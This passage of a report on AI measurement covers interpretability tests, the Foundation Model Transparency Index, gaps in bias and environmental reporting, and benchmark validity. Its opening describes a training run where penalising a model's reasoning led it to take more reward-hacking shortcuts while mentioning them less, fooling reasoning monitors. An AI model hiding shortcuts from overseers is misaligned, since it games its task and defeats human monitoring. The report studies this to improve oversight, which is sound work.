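If those signs track the number of shortcuts, 100 at the start of training became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. The behaviour got worse, but someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a dramatic one.

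The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the penalty on the reasoning was fairly clearly the cause, because in a comparable run where it no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to any test of faithfulness that developers might train against.

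A model might also be able to leave things out of its reasoning without any such training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed yet. Such control makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of clean behaviour, though it doesn't show that a model hides anything.

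### No answer key for explanations

A large model's explanation can't be checked against an answer key, because nobody has the right explanation of why the model gave a particular answer. Physicists, by contrast, could redo the calculations when they found errors in their benchmarks' answer keys. NIST's catalogue includes feature recall, the share of the inputs a model uses that an explanation identifies. If the model uses four inputs and the explanation names three of them, the score is 75%. The tester must already know which inputs the model uses, which is possible for a small model built with a known mechanism but not for a commercial chatbot.

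More access to a model would not provide a single correct explanation to check others against. Its developer can already read every weight and keep a complete and correct record of the calculation. An explanation has to leave out most of that record, and what it can leave out depends on who is asking. When a model refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know what to change, the lender's engineer wants to find a fault, and the regulator wants to know whether race played a part. Each could receive a different true explanation of the same refusal.

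Most interpretability tests are better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. If a saliency map stays the same after testers randomize the model's weights, it doesn't explain that model, and if a model's stated reasoning omits a planted hint that changed its answer, the reasoning has left out a real cause. Passing such tests is weaker evidence, much as a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Testers can sometimes prove robustness, but nobody has yet defined the correct explanation of a large model precisely enough to prove that they have found it.

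## Transparency: scoring what developers disclose

Suppose two companies sell identical copies of a model. Company A publishes its training data sources, test results and known faults, while company B publishes only its prices. Tests of accuracy, robustness or bias would give the same results for both, but A is far more transparent. Transparency depends mostly on what the developer does. It also depends on the audience, because a technical paper that helps an engineer may be useless to a loan applicant.

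Nobody can measure transparency from the model alone, so testers examine what the developer has published. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main instrument for doing this. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many uses.

### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which appeared in December 2025. In that edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its use and effects. For example, a developer earns one point for disclosing how much energy the final training run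 used and another for disclosing how often it enforces its usage rules.

The researchers score each company on its flagship model. They first gather the relevant documents or ask the company to write a report that addresses every indicator. Two researchers then independently mark each indicator 1 or 0 and discuss any disagreements. Finally, they send the company its scores with the reasons, and the company can object or supply more information.

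Marking each item 1 or 0 leaves less room for subjective judgement, but a company that discloses slightly too little gets the same 0 as one that discloses nothing. Under the 2025 rules, a company can also earn a point without disclosing the information if it states that it lacks it and names who has it. Writer, which sells models to businesses, had stated that it lacks usage information from the businesses that deploy its models. It earned all five points for usage data in 2025, although no company published detailed figures on how much people use its model.

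### How far the scorers agree

Suppose two people judge the same 100 indicators. They agree on 50 passes and 30 fails and split the other 20 evenly, so each passes 10 indicators that the other fails. Their raw agreement is 80%. But each of them passed 60 indicators, and two people who handed out 60 passes at random would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Cohen's kappa, which NIST's catalogue files under accountability and transparency, discounts this agreement by chance:

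κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

In the 2023 edition, the scorers agreed on 85.2% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.67. In 2025, they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements. If both scorers passed 31% of the indicators, which is about the average score before companies responded, chance agreement would be 57% and kappa about 0.75.

Kappa is less helpful for a company that passes nearly everything, as IBM did in 2025 with 95 points. If two scorers each passed 95 of 100 indicators and disagreed on only six, their raw agreement would be 94%, but kappa would be 0.37 because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. An index should report both raw agreement and kappa.

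Scorers who agree may still have missed the same document. For six companies that did not write their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside the human search. On average, the agent found information that people had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on 8. Not every find would change a score, but the search is a source of error that kappa doesn't measure.

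The companies' responses also raised the scores. In 2023, eight companies contested their scores, which rose by an average of 1.25 points. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. A few clarifications could have reversed the order of Google (41) and Amazon (39), so their final scores are too close to show which company is more transparent.

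Even the published totals are inconsistent. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 46 in one passage and 43 in another, and Meta's as both 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 fit the reported average of 40.69.

### Three editions on different scales

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Public documents | Reports by the companies | 7 reports by companies, 6 by the researchers |
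| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Raw agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The indicators stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but the method changed. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked 19 developers for reports and received 14. In these reports, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of about 17 indicators each. Much of the rise in 2024 was therefore a real gain in transparency caused by the measurement itself. The researchers intended this effect, although a measurement that changes what it measures is usually a problem.

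The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones and only 9 stayed the same. The researchers also made several indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

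The set of companies also changed. Four were new to the index in 2025, and they averaged 21.5 points. The nine that had also taken part in 2024 averaged 49, only about 5 or 6 points less than the year before. Most of the overall 17-point drop therefore came from the change in companies. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. This drop matters because companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Part of the gap arises because researchers can't find unpublished information. But the companies that wrote reports also scored higher (4.6 points against 3.5) on six indicators that depend on something that has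 to be public, such as a change log or released model weights, so they were probably more transparent to begin with.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from individual disclosures. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. Neither company disclosed the same information for its flagship model in 2025. Meta had given the number and type of its chips, but later gave only the type and the total hours of use. These comparisons hold the company and the question fixed, unlike the averages. To join the editions into one series, someone would have to score the same documents under both the old and new indicators.

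### What a total hides

In 2025, OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but they disclosed mostly different things. They received the same mark on only 53 of the 100 indicators, so both earned a point on just 10, OpenAI alone on 25 and DeepSeek alone on 22. OpenAI earned most of the points for monitoring its model after release and none for basic information such as the model's size and architecture. DeepSeek did the reverse. DeepSeek's disclosures would therefore be more useful to someone studying the model's design, and OpenAI's to someone reporting a security flaw.

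Giving every indicator one point is also a choice of weights. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, and only one covers whether the training data overlap with the test questions, so the first topic counts twelve times as much. An index designer who splits a topic into more indicators gives it more weight, perhaps without meaning to.

Different weights can change the ranking. OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources such as data and computing power, and DeepSeek earned at least 7. If those points counted double, OpenAI would have at most 38 points and DeepSeek at least 39. A journalist concerned about copyright might well prefer that weighting, while a company worried about misuse might want them to count for less.

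A company that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as transparent as one that scores 40. But the researchers publish the result for every indicator, so readers can look up what a particular company discloses about a particular topic. For most purposes, these 100 individual results are more informative than the total.

### Disclosed, true and usable

A point in the index shows that a company disclosed something. The statement's truth and its usability for readers are separate measurands.

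IBM, for example, disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for three stages of experiments and training. An outsider can check that IBM published these figures and that they add up to the total, but would need the company's accounts to verify that it spent $4 million on data.

An accurate disclosure can also be hard to use. Meta reported that training its Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions on a "location-based" measure and 0 tons on a "market-based" one. The first figure reflects the electricity grids where training took place, and the second accounts for the clean energy Meta buys. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who doesn't know the difference could conclude that training caused no emissions.

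Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how their models performed on capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a customer who reads that a model scored 90% can't tell whether some of the questions were in its training data.

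The three measurands need different methods. Measuring disclosure requires a search of public documents, while checking whether the disclosures are true requires access to records, staff or the model. To measure usability, a tester would have to give the documents to their intended readers and set them a task, such as deciding whether a model is suitable for a hospital. Researchers have tested explanations this way and found that people sometimes made worse decisions when given accurate information, so a longer document is not necessarily more useful.

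### What METR saw and the public did not

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR examined the material redacted from the public version and judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of another report, on the risks of models automating research and development. It published both its original review and an update that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see which version of the report each judgement applied to.

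A disclosure score would not capture what a company leaves out of such a report. In 2025, Anthropic was one of only four companies to earn the point for evaluating its model's risks and publishing the results at release, but a company can earn that point without publishing all its evidence. It could also mislead readers without publishing anything false, by omitting unfavourable facts. METR could look for such omissions in the sabotage report because it had the full text, but readers of the public version could not.

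Even a full and accurate report can be hard to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* is 186 pages long. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* is one reader's attempt to work out and explain one of the three kinds of risk the report covers.

Outsiders who read METR's reviews can't check the removed passages themselves. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR relies on Anthropic for access. An independent reviewer still helps considerably, because it has less reason than the developer to present the evidence favourably.

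### Standard forms for documentation

The idea of standard documents for AI dates largely from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet explains why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and report its performance, including for different groups of people.

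Developers have adopted these documents unevenly, and calling a document a "model card" guarantees little about its contents. In the 2025 index, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, although many of them publish a model card or technical report. Documentary standards could help by specifying what these documents must contain.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system. It gives developers common terms for this information and relates it to the needs of different readers. If two companies describe their training data in the same terms, a buyer can at least compare the descriptions. But a taxonomy doesn't specify how much disclosure is enough or produce a score.

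The EU has gone further for general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show how they will comply with the AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers items such as a model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use, and specifies who should receive each one. Some items go to companies that build products on the model, and others go only to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, which have to request them.

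The public does not automatically receive this information. Wan and colleagues point out that the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it. A company could therefore complete the whole form and earn no points for it in the index, which counts only public disclosures. The difference in measurands is reasonable because the AI Office and the public are different audiences. The AI Office can also use its legal powers to investigate whether a statement is true, while the public usually has to trust the developer.

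Signatories of the code scored 11 points more than other companies in the 2025 index, but without IBM the difference falls to 4. Wan and colleagues believe the code came too late to affect the scores. They expect a larger effect from the AI Act's separate requirement to publish a summary of a model's training data, and have aligned their indicators with the EU's template for that summary. If scores rise in the next edition, some of the increase may be due to this requirement.

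One of NIST's "zero drafts" also covers documentation of datasets and models, but it was still only an outline in March 2026. All these documents record what a developer states about itself, so even a complete form is evidence only of disclosure, and its truth and usability need separate checks.

### Does a disclosure score reward paperwork?

A company can improve its score without improving anything else. Bommasani and colleagues note, for example, that a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but keeps this private does not. They also warn that companies may use transparency to look responsible and avoid stricter regulation.

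The 2025 edition provides some evidence that disclosures were written to score well. The researchers gave companies a sample answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the format of the samples. This made the reports easier to compare, which may have been what the researchers wanted. But part of IBM's 95 points reflects the effort it put into the report, and a company with fewer staff or less interest in the index might not make that effort.

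A score of 0 also doesn't show why a company withheld information. Google argues that publishing how much computing power it used, together with other details of a model, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. Some of these reasons may be good, but outsiders can't easily judge them, and companies have an interest in exaggerating them.

The best reply to the charge of rewarding paperwork is that outsiders can easily check whether a company has disclosed something. They don't need access to the model or the company's cooperation, and anyone who doubts a mark in the index can read the published reason for it. Checking one disputed mark takes little time, even though the 2025 edition took a year to produce, because most of the effort went into designing indicators, searching and corresponding with companies.

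Disclosures can also contain valuable information. An earlier study looked for evidence that 16 companies were keeping a promise to the US government to protect their models' weights from theft, and found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but some of the 8 described their measures for the first time because of the index.

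Once a company makes a specific statement, others can try to disprove it. An auditor with access to the company's records would not have to check every disclosure. If 4 of 40 disclosures were false, an auditor who checked 10 at random would find at least one of the false ones about 70% of the time. The company would not know in advance which 10 the auditor would choose, so every false statement would be a considerable risk.

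## Why accuracy and robustness are measured more often

Testers can count disclosures, compare error rates between groups and check explanations against planted causes, but they do so far less often than they count right answers. In its 2021 planning draft, NIST wrote that its evaluations had "typically focused" on accuracy and robustness of performance. It noted two exceptions in a footnote, bias in face recognition and bias in information retrieval (the technology behind search engines), and described its work on explainability as "nascent".

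NIST used "robustness" mostly to mean robustness to accidents, such as noisy data or a change of subject matter. It listed model security with bias and privacy, among properties that people had long considered outside AI's scope. Attacks on models have since become a large field of research, so part of what now counts as robustness was neglected until fairly recently.

### How large the gap is

Research papers show the same pattern. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language and image processing between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy or error rate appeared in 76 papers, and the F-score or its equivalent for images in 74. Testing on data unlike the training data, a basic check of robustness, appeared in 53. None analysed fairness. Only 26 gave any kind of error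 bar, so even the most common measurements were often incomplete by a metrologist's standards.

NIST's Metrology Center, the online catalogue of metrics, has more recent data. Its late November 2026 version has 146 entries, each filed under one or more characteristics from the AI Risk Management Framework. The table omits seven general methods, such as user surveys and field pilots, that are filed under every characteristic.

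| Heading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience | 41 | Attack success rate, jailbreaking, robustness certificates |
| Explainability and interpretability | 24 | Infidelity, satisfaction scales, number of rules in a model |
| Fairness | 21 | Demographic parity, equalised odds, CrowS-Pairs |
| Accountability and transparency | 12 | Cohen's kappa and seven other statistics of agreement between annotators |

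The other four entries in the last row are a benchmark of moral judgements, a rating of users' trust, a check on explanations and a test of truthfulness. None of the 12 entries measures what a developer discloses. Accuracy and bias share a heading, "Accurate & Bias-Managed", which has 28 entries. Of these, 19 don't appear under fairness, and most of those 19 are ordinary tests of whether a model answers correctly, such as the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU.

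These counts are only a rough guide. Six of the 41 security entries just describe the size of an attacker's changes, with separate entries for three definitions of size. NIST accepts submissions from the public and doesn't endorse or validate what it lists. Most importantly, a metric can be listed even if nobody uses it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the results that developers reported for seven leading models of 2025 on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 possible safety and responsible AI results. Three of those five were for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

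The nine neglected benchmarks include tests of jailbreaking, or getting a model to drop its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the only model with a reported result on one of these, StrongREJECT. So for chatbots, the reporting gap is mostly between capability and everything else, including robustness against misuse. Stanford HAI points out that developers test for such risks internally but rarely publish results on benchmarks that would let outsiders compare models.

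A broader study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers bias and six other social impacts, including privacy, environmental effects and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outsiders'.

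Part of that difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies of these seven topics, so a study that ignored all of them would almost never have been included, whereas a developer that reported nothing scored 0. The scores also measure how fully a source reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Still, an average of 0.77 is below the score for a vague mention, regardless of the comparison.

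### Reusing the answer key

A tester who has measured accuracy can measure some kinds of robustness with little extra work. If 1,000 photographs already have labels, the tester can blur them, run the model again and use the same labels. Measuring bias on those photographs requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and measuring interpretability requires knowing why the model gave each answer.

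Hutchinson and colleagues describe the same advantage more formally. They list six assumptions that together let a tester treat accuracy as a measure of whether a model suits its job. Some robustness tests drop only the assumption that the test data resemble what the model will meet in use. Fairness tests commonly drop two others: that all mistakes are equally bad, and that the tester can ignore the input once the model has answered, which would rule out splitting the results by group. Interpretability is excluded even earlier, when the tester decides to judge the model only by its answers.

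Whether testers have ground truth predicts the quality of a measurement better than which attribute they are measuring. NIST's measurements of bias are detailed in face recognition, where testers have ground truth, but measurements of robustness are much less dependable for open-ended text, where testers often lack it.

However, ground truth is partly a matter of convention. Panellists at a June 2021 NIST workshop discussed what to do when people disagree about the right answer, which happens even in surprisingly simple tasks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* reports that information retrieval researchers pick one person's judgement, but that not all language researchers accept this solution. Accuracy is therefore measured more often partly because researchers are willing to settle on one set of answers.

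### Scores that can stand alone

Accuracy is easy to write as a formula, so developers can train for it and leaderboards can rank models by it. That may not explain why it is measured more often, because fairness and interpretability have formulas too. Demographic parity, a fairness measure, fits on one line, and infidelity, an interpretability measure, is not much longer. Researchers also rank models by robust accuracy, even though they can usually only estimate it.

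The formulas do differ in what a perfect score requires. Without cheating, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy only by getting every answer right, and 100% robust accuracy only if its answers also stay right under every permitted change. But a lender can achieve perfect demographic parity and equalised odds by approving loans by lottery, which treats good and bad borrowers in every group alike and is useless for lending. A useless explanation method can likewise get a perfect score for stability.

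Measures like demographic parity work as constraints on some other goal. A leaderboard can rank models by accuracy alone, but one that ranked them by demographic parity alone would put random selection first. It would need to combine parity with a second score, and someone would have to choose the weights. Accuracy and robustness may so often be measured together because both measure how well a system does its task.

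### Disagreement about definitions

Eight of the 21 fairness entries in NIST's catalogue are formal definitions of fair treatment, and some of them conflict. When someone at the 2021 workshop asked whether fairness has a universal definition, the panel said no, though one panelist added that the field needs a reasonable definition to make progress.

Robustness has no universal definition either, but researchers who study image classifiers settled on a few definitions and limits, such as 8 steps of colour on small photographs, without having to prove that 8 was the right number.

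Such a compromise is harder to reach for fairness, because choosing between equal precision and equal error rates decides which people bear the mistakes. A person may be denied a loan as a result, which doesn't happen when researchers choose 8 steps instead of 10. Whoever loses from the choice has good reason to reject the convention.

Even so, people can measure a difference between groups without agreeing on when it becomes unfair. NIST reports several error rates for each demographic group and leaves others to decide what difference is acceptable. New York City law specifies one ratio for hiring tools, and auditors calculate it despite the disagreement. Without agreement, though, people can't set a pass mark, and a developer may see little point in publishing a number that has none.

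### Involving people

*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues at NPL, 2024) divides the characteristics of trustworthy AI into three groups, which seem to fit the gap in measurement well. Robustness, reliability and security are technical. Interpretability, explainability, privacy and freedom from bias are socio-technical, because they involve how people interact with the technology. Transparency, accountability and fairness are social.

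By this account, testers measure a characteristic less often the more it depends on people. The catalogue's counts roughly fit this pattern, with 41 entries for security, 24 for explainability and 12 for transparency. One possible reason is that measurements involving human participants may require informed consent or ethical approval. Ten of the 24 explainability entries carry a notice saying so, compared with one of the 41 security entries.

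Human participants make a test slow and expensive. Suppose people make the right decision 70% of the time without an explanation, and a tester wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 75%. If each person makes one decision, the tester needs about 1,250 people with the explanation and another 1,250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Asking each person for many decisions reduces the number of people needed, but the tester still has to recruit people again when the developer replaces the model, whereas an accuracy benchmark only has to be rerun.

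Workshop participants described a range of measures, from performance to effectiveness. Performance measures are cheap, have a defined objective and are easy to repeat. Effectiveness measures show how much a technology helps in its final application, and they tend to be expensive, hard to repeat and less clearly defined.

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital, shows why the second kind is sometimes unavoidable. It estimated a patient's risk of sepsis and sent the estimate to a specialised nurse. The nurse then called a doctor, who ordered treatment, so even a perfectly accurate warning could not help a patient if the doctor ignored the call. Madeleine Clare Elish of Google, who had shadowed one of the nurses, told the workshop that nobody could evaluate the technical part effectively outside this setting.

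NPL's grouping explains the cost of some tests, but two characteristics don't fit it. Resistance to jailbreaking is a technical characteristic, and Stanford HAI considers it more uniformly applicable than fairness, where a metric that works for a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis. Under the grouping, developers would be expected to report jailbreak resistance routinely, but they vary widely in whether and how they do. Transparency is a social characteristic, so it would be expected to be among the hardest to score. But two people scoring the 2025 transparency index agreed on 89% of judgements, and they needed no participants.

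Transparency was easy to score because the index measures what companies disclose, not whether readers can use it. Most attributes offer a similar choice of what to measure. A tester can calculate infidelity or study how people use explanations, and can compare error rates between groups or find out how the errors affected people's lives. How much a measurement relies on people therefore depends more on the measurand than on the attribute. Adel and colleagues come close to this distinction when they put freedom from bias and fairness in separate groups.

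### Access to data and models

Some measurements are rare because few people can make them. Panellists at the workshop said that companies find it hard to build suitable test data, especially for fairness and bias, and suggested that government could help. Outsiders also can't inspect the weights of a commercial model or see how its developer treats the people who label its data.

Limited access to information explains the figures on labour fairly well. Reuel and colleagues found that only 15 of 186 release reports from developers (8%) mentioned the work of labelling data and moderating content. Outsiders had published almost nothing on it either, because the information has to come from the developer.

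Limited access to models doesn't explain the figures on bias. Anyone can send prompts to a chatbot and compare its answers about different groups, and outsiders have published many detailed studies of this kind. If access were the main obstacle to measuring bias, developers should have reported more than outsiders, because they have the best access, but they reported much less.

### What developers gain from reporting

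Developers have more reason to publish capability scores, which help to sell a model, than bias scores, which mostly attract criticism. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people with experience of developing models at commercial and non-profit organisations. One at a for-profit company said that evaluations of social impact often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common this is, but a speaker from the bank Capital One made a similar point at NIST's workshop in 2021, saying that business metrics are central to evaluating models in operation.

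Developers reported on sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than on any other social impact. One interviewee attributed this to companies' fear for their reputation. Another thought that sensitive content is easier to measure than the other impacts, at least once the tester has chosen a cultural background. Both may be right, so this case can't show how much of the difference is due to incentives and how much to ease of measurement.

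Environmental costs are a much better test of whether developers report what they can measure well. A company can measure its electricity use with a calibrated meter, so energy use is among the most measurable things about an AI system. If measurability determined what developers report, they would report energy use. Weighting Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages by the number of models released gives the following scores for developers' reports, on the scale from 0 to 3.

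| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Reporting on environmental costs almost disappeared within three years. Emissions can be hard to calculate because they depend on where the electricity comes from, and some providers of computing power won't say where their data centres are. But developers of early models reported these costs, and electricity use has not become harder to measure since. One interviewee said reporting declined because the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad.

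The average can drop without any one company becoming less open, because the set of developers changes from year to year. But comparisons within companies also show declines. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and 2, but only vaguely for the latest model in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

Political priorities may have contributed. The interviewee who described when evaluations run also said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The interviews took place in September 2025, eight months after the Trump administration took office and two months after it told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to diversity. But the average score for bias had already fallen in 2024, so the administration can't have started the decline, even if it discouraged some companies from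 reversing it. The average went back up to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out that quarter.

Governments can also have the opposite effect. New York City employers publish few bias audits, and they publish those because a law requires it. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are. Both examples fit the interviewee's remark about regulation.

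### Whether metrics are scarce at all

Another possible explanation is that bias and interpretability have plenty of metrics but lack validation, agreement and use, whereas the explanations above all depend on good measurements being missing. NIST's catalogue supports this alternative, with 24 entries for bias and 21 for interpretability, as do the more than 30 fairness metrics proposed for recommender systems alone. At the 2021 workshop, Rachel Bellamy of IBM likewise said that many metrics exist, but that knowing which to use requires knowledge of the field and the setting.

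The history of robustness also supports this reading. Comparisons of image classifiers became much more reliable once researchers had a standard set of attacks and a public leaderboard, although the metric stayed the same.

However, fewer of these measures are practical for large language models than the totals suggest. Of the 24 explainability entries, ten involve human participants. Five more count features such as a model's rules or coefficients, which is of little use for a network with billions of weights. Two require the tester to know in advance which inputs the model uses. The remaining seven include one designed for images. Several of the fairness definitions are also limited because they presuppose a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a job, and a chatbot makes no such decision when it writes a bedtime story.

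So the rival reading is largely right about systems that classify people, where testers have suitable metrics and mainly need to agree on which to report. It is only partly right about chatbots, because some chatbot metrics failed when researchers checked them. For example, standard bias scores didn't predict bias in longer texts. Adopting faulty metrics more widely wouldn't help.

Neither explanation fits transparency well. The transparency index already gives fairly repeatable scores for disclosure, but far fewer companies agreed to write reports for it in 2025 than in 2024.

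The bias benchmark BBQ has been public for years, has an exact formula and needs no human participants, yet at most two of the seven developers in Stanford HAI's comparison published a result on it. Most of the seven didn't publish a result on any of the other eight benchmarks either. The flaws in BBQ's score might be a good reason to avoid it, but it's unlikely that these developers had a technical objection to every benchmark.

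## Research that would close the gap

Research can produce scores sound enough for buyers and regulators to demand, though it can't make a developer publish a bias score that it would rather keep private. Few bias or interpretability scores are that sound today. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation listed open questions in AI measurement in the same blog post that criticised benchmarks without error bars. Keller and colleagues arrange the questions under three headings.

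| Heading | Topics | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Construct validity, generalisation, benchmark design, new measuring instruments | How well do tests before deployment predict risks and impacts after it? |
| Interpretation | Uncertainty, baselines, comparison of models, reporting | How can testers compare or combine the results of different evaluations? |
| Field measurement | Downstream outcomes, consultation with users and the public | How can researchers measure the causal effect of safeguards? |

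Most of these questions apply to any property of an AI system, but the list doesn't include bias or interpretability as something to measure. One question is whether a model's reasoning and internal activity could make other measurements more reliable, so interpretability appears only as a measurement tool. On transparency, the list covers only the reporting of benchmarks and test results, not whether developers disclose information about their training data or data workers. It covers robustness more directly, with two questions: how to distinguish worst-case from average performance, and how much results depend on the prompt.

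Keller and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive. Bias may be missing because the AI Action Plan, which they cite as part of NIST's mandate, told NIST to remove references to diversity. Whatever the reason, researchers who want to measure bias as dependably as accuracy will have to work through the general questions for bias on their own.

### Validating benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often the makers of language-model benchmarks check that a test measures what its name suggests. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

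| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

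The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people would accept. Definitions were often contested in alignment benchmarks, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness". The figure for validity evidence is also generous, because the reviewers counted any evidence, including a paper's own suggestion that its design captured what users want.

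The reviewers' judgements are themselves fairly rough measurements. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that assumes chance picks every option equally often. On a question with four options, that corresponds to giving the same answer for about 64% of papers. The decimals in the table therefore mean little, but errors of this kind could hardly account for the difference between 16% and a majority.

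Many benchmarks also use whatever data are easy to get. About 12% used only such data, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it doesn't predict how well a language model will handle large numbers.

Another common fault is measuring two skills at once. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models. A model that gets 90% of the answers right but formats only 80% of them correctly scores about 72%, so it ranks below a model that gets 75% right and makes no formatting mistakes. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately or letting the model try again.

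A more formal check compares several tests of the same thing. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, tests of one concept should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also separate that concept from others (discriminant validity). The simplest statistical model of this treats each test score as

score = loading × trait + error

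where the trait is the thing that the tests are supposed to share, and the loading is how strongly a test reflects it. If the errors are independent and the scores and the trait are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two good tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

Bias tests have already failed a check of this sort. Lum and colleagues found no significant correlation between standard metrics of gender bias and similar metrics for realistic writing tasks. Under the model above, a correlation near zero means that at least one of the tests barely measures the trait, or that "gender bias" isn't a single trait and needs to be split up. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to run several bias tests of each kind on the same few dozen AI models.

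Studies that compare bias tests should also include a capability test. The bias score in BBQ is multiplied by the model's error rate, so it shrinks as models get better at answering, even if their remaining mistakes are just as stereotyped. If BBQ scores correlated more strongly with capability than with other bias tests, they would lack discriminant validity. Checking this would take less work than building another benchmark and would be more useful.

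### Models with a known property

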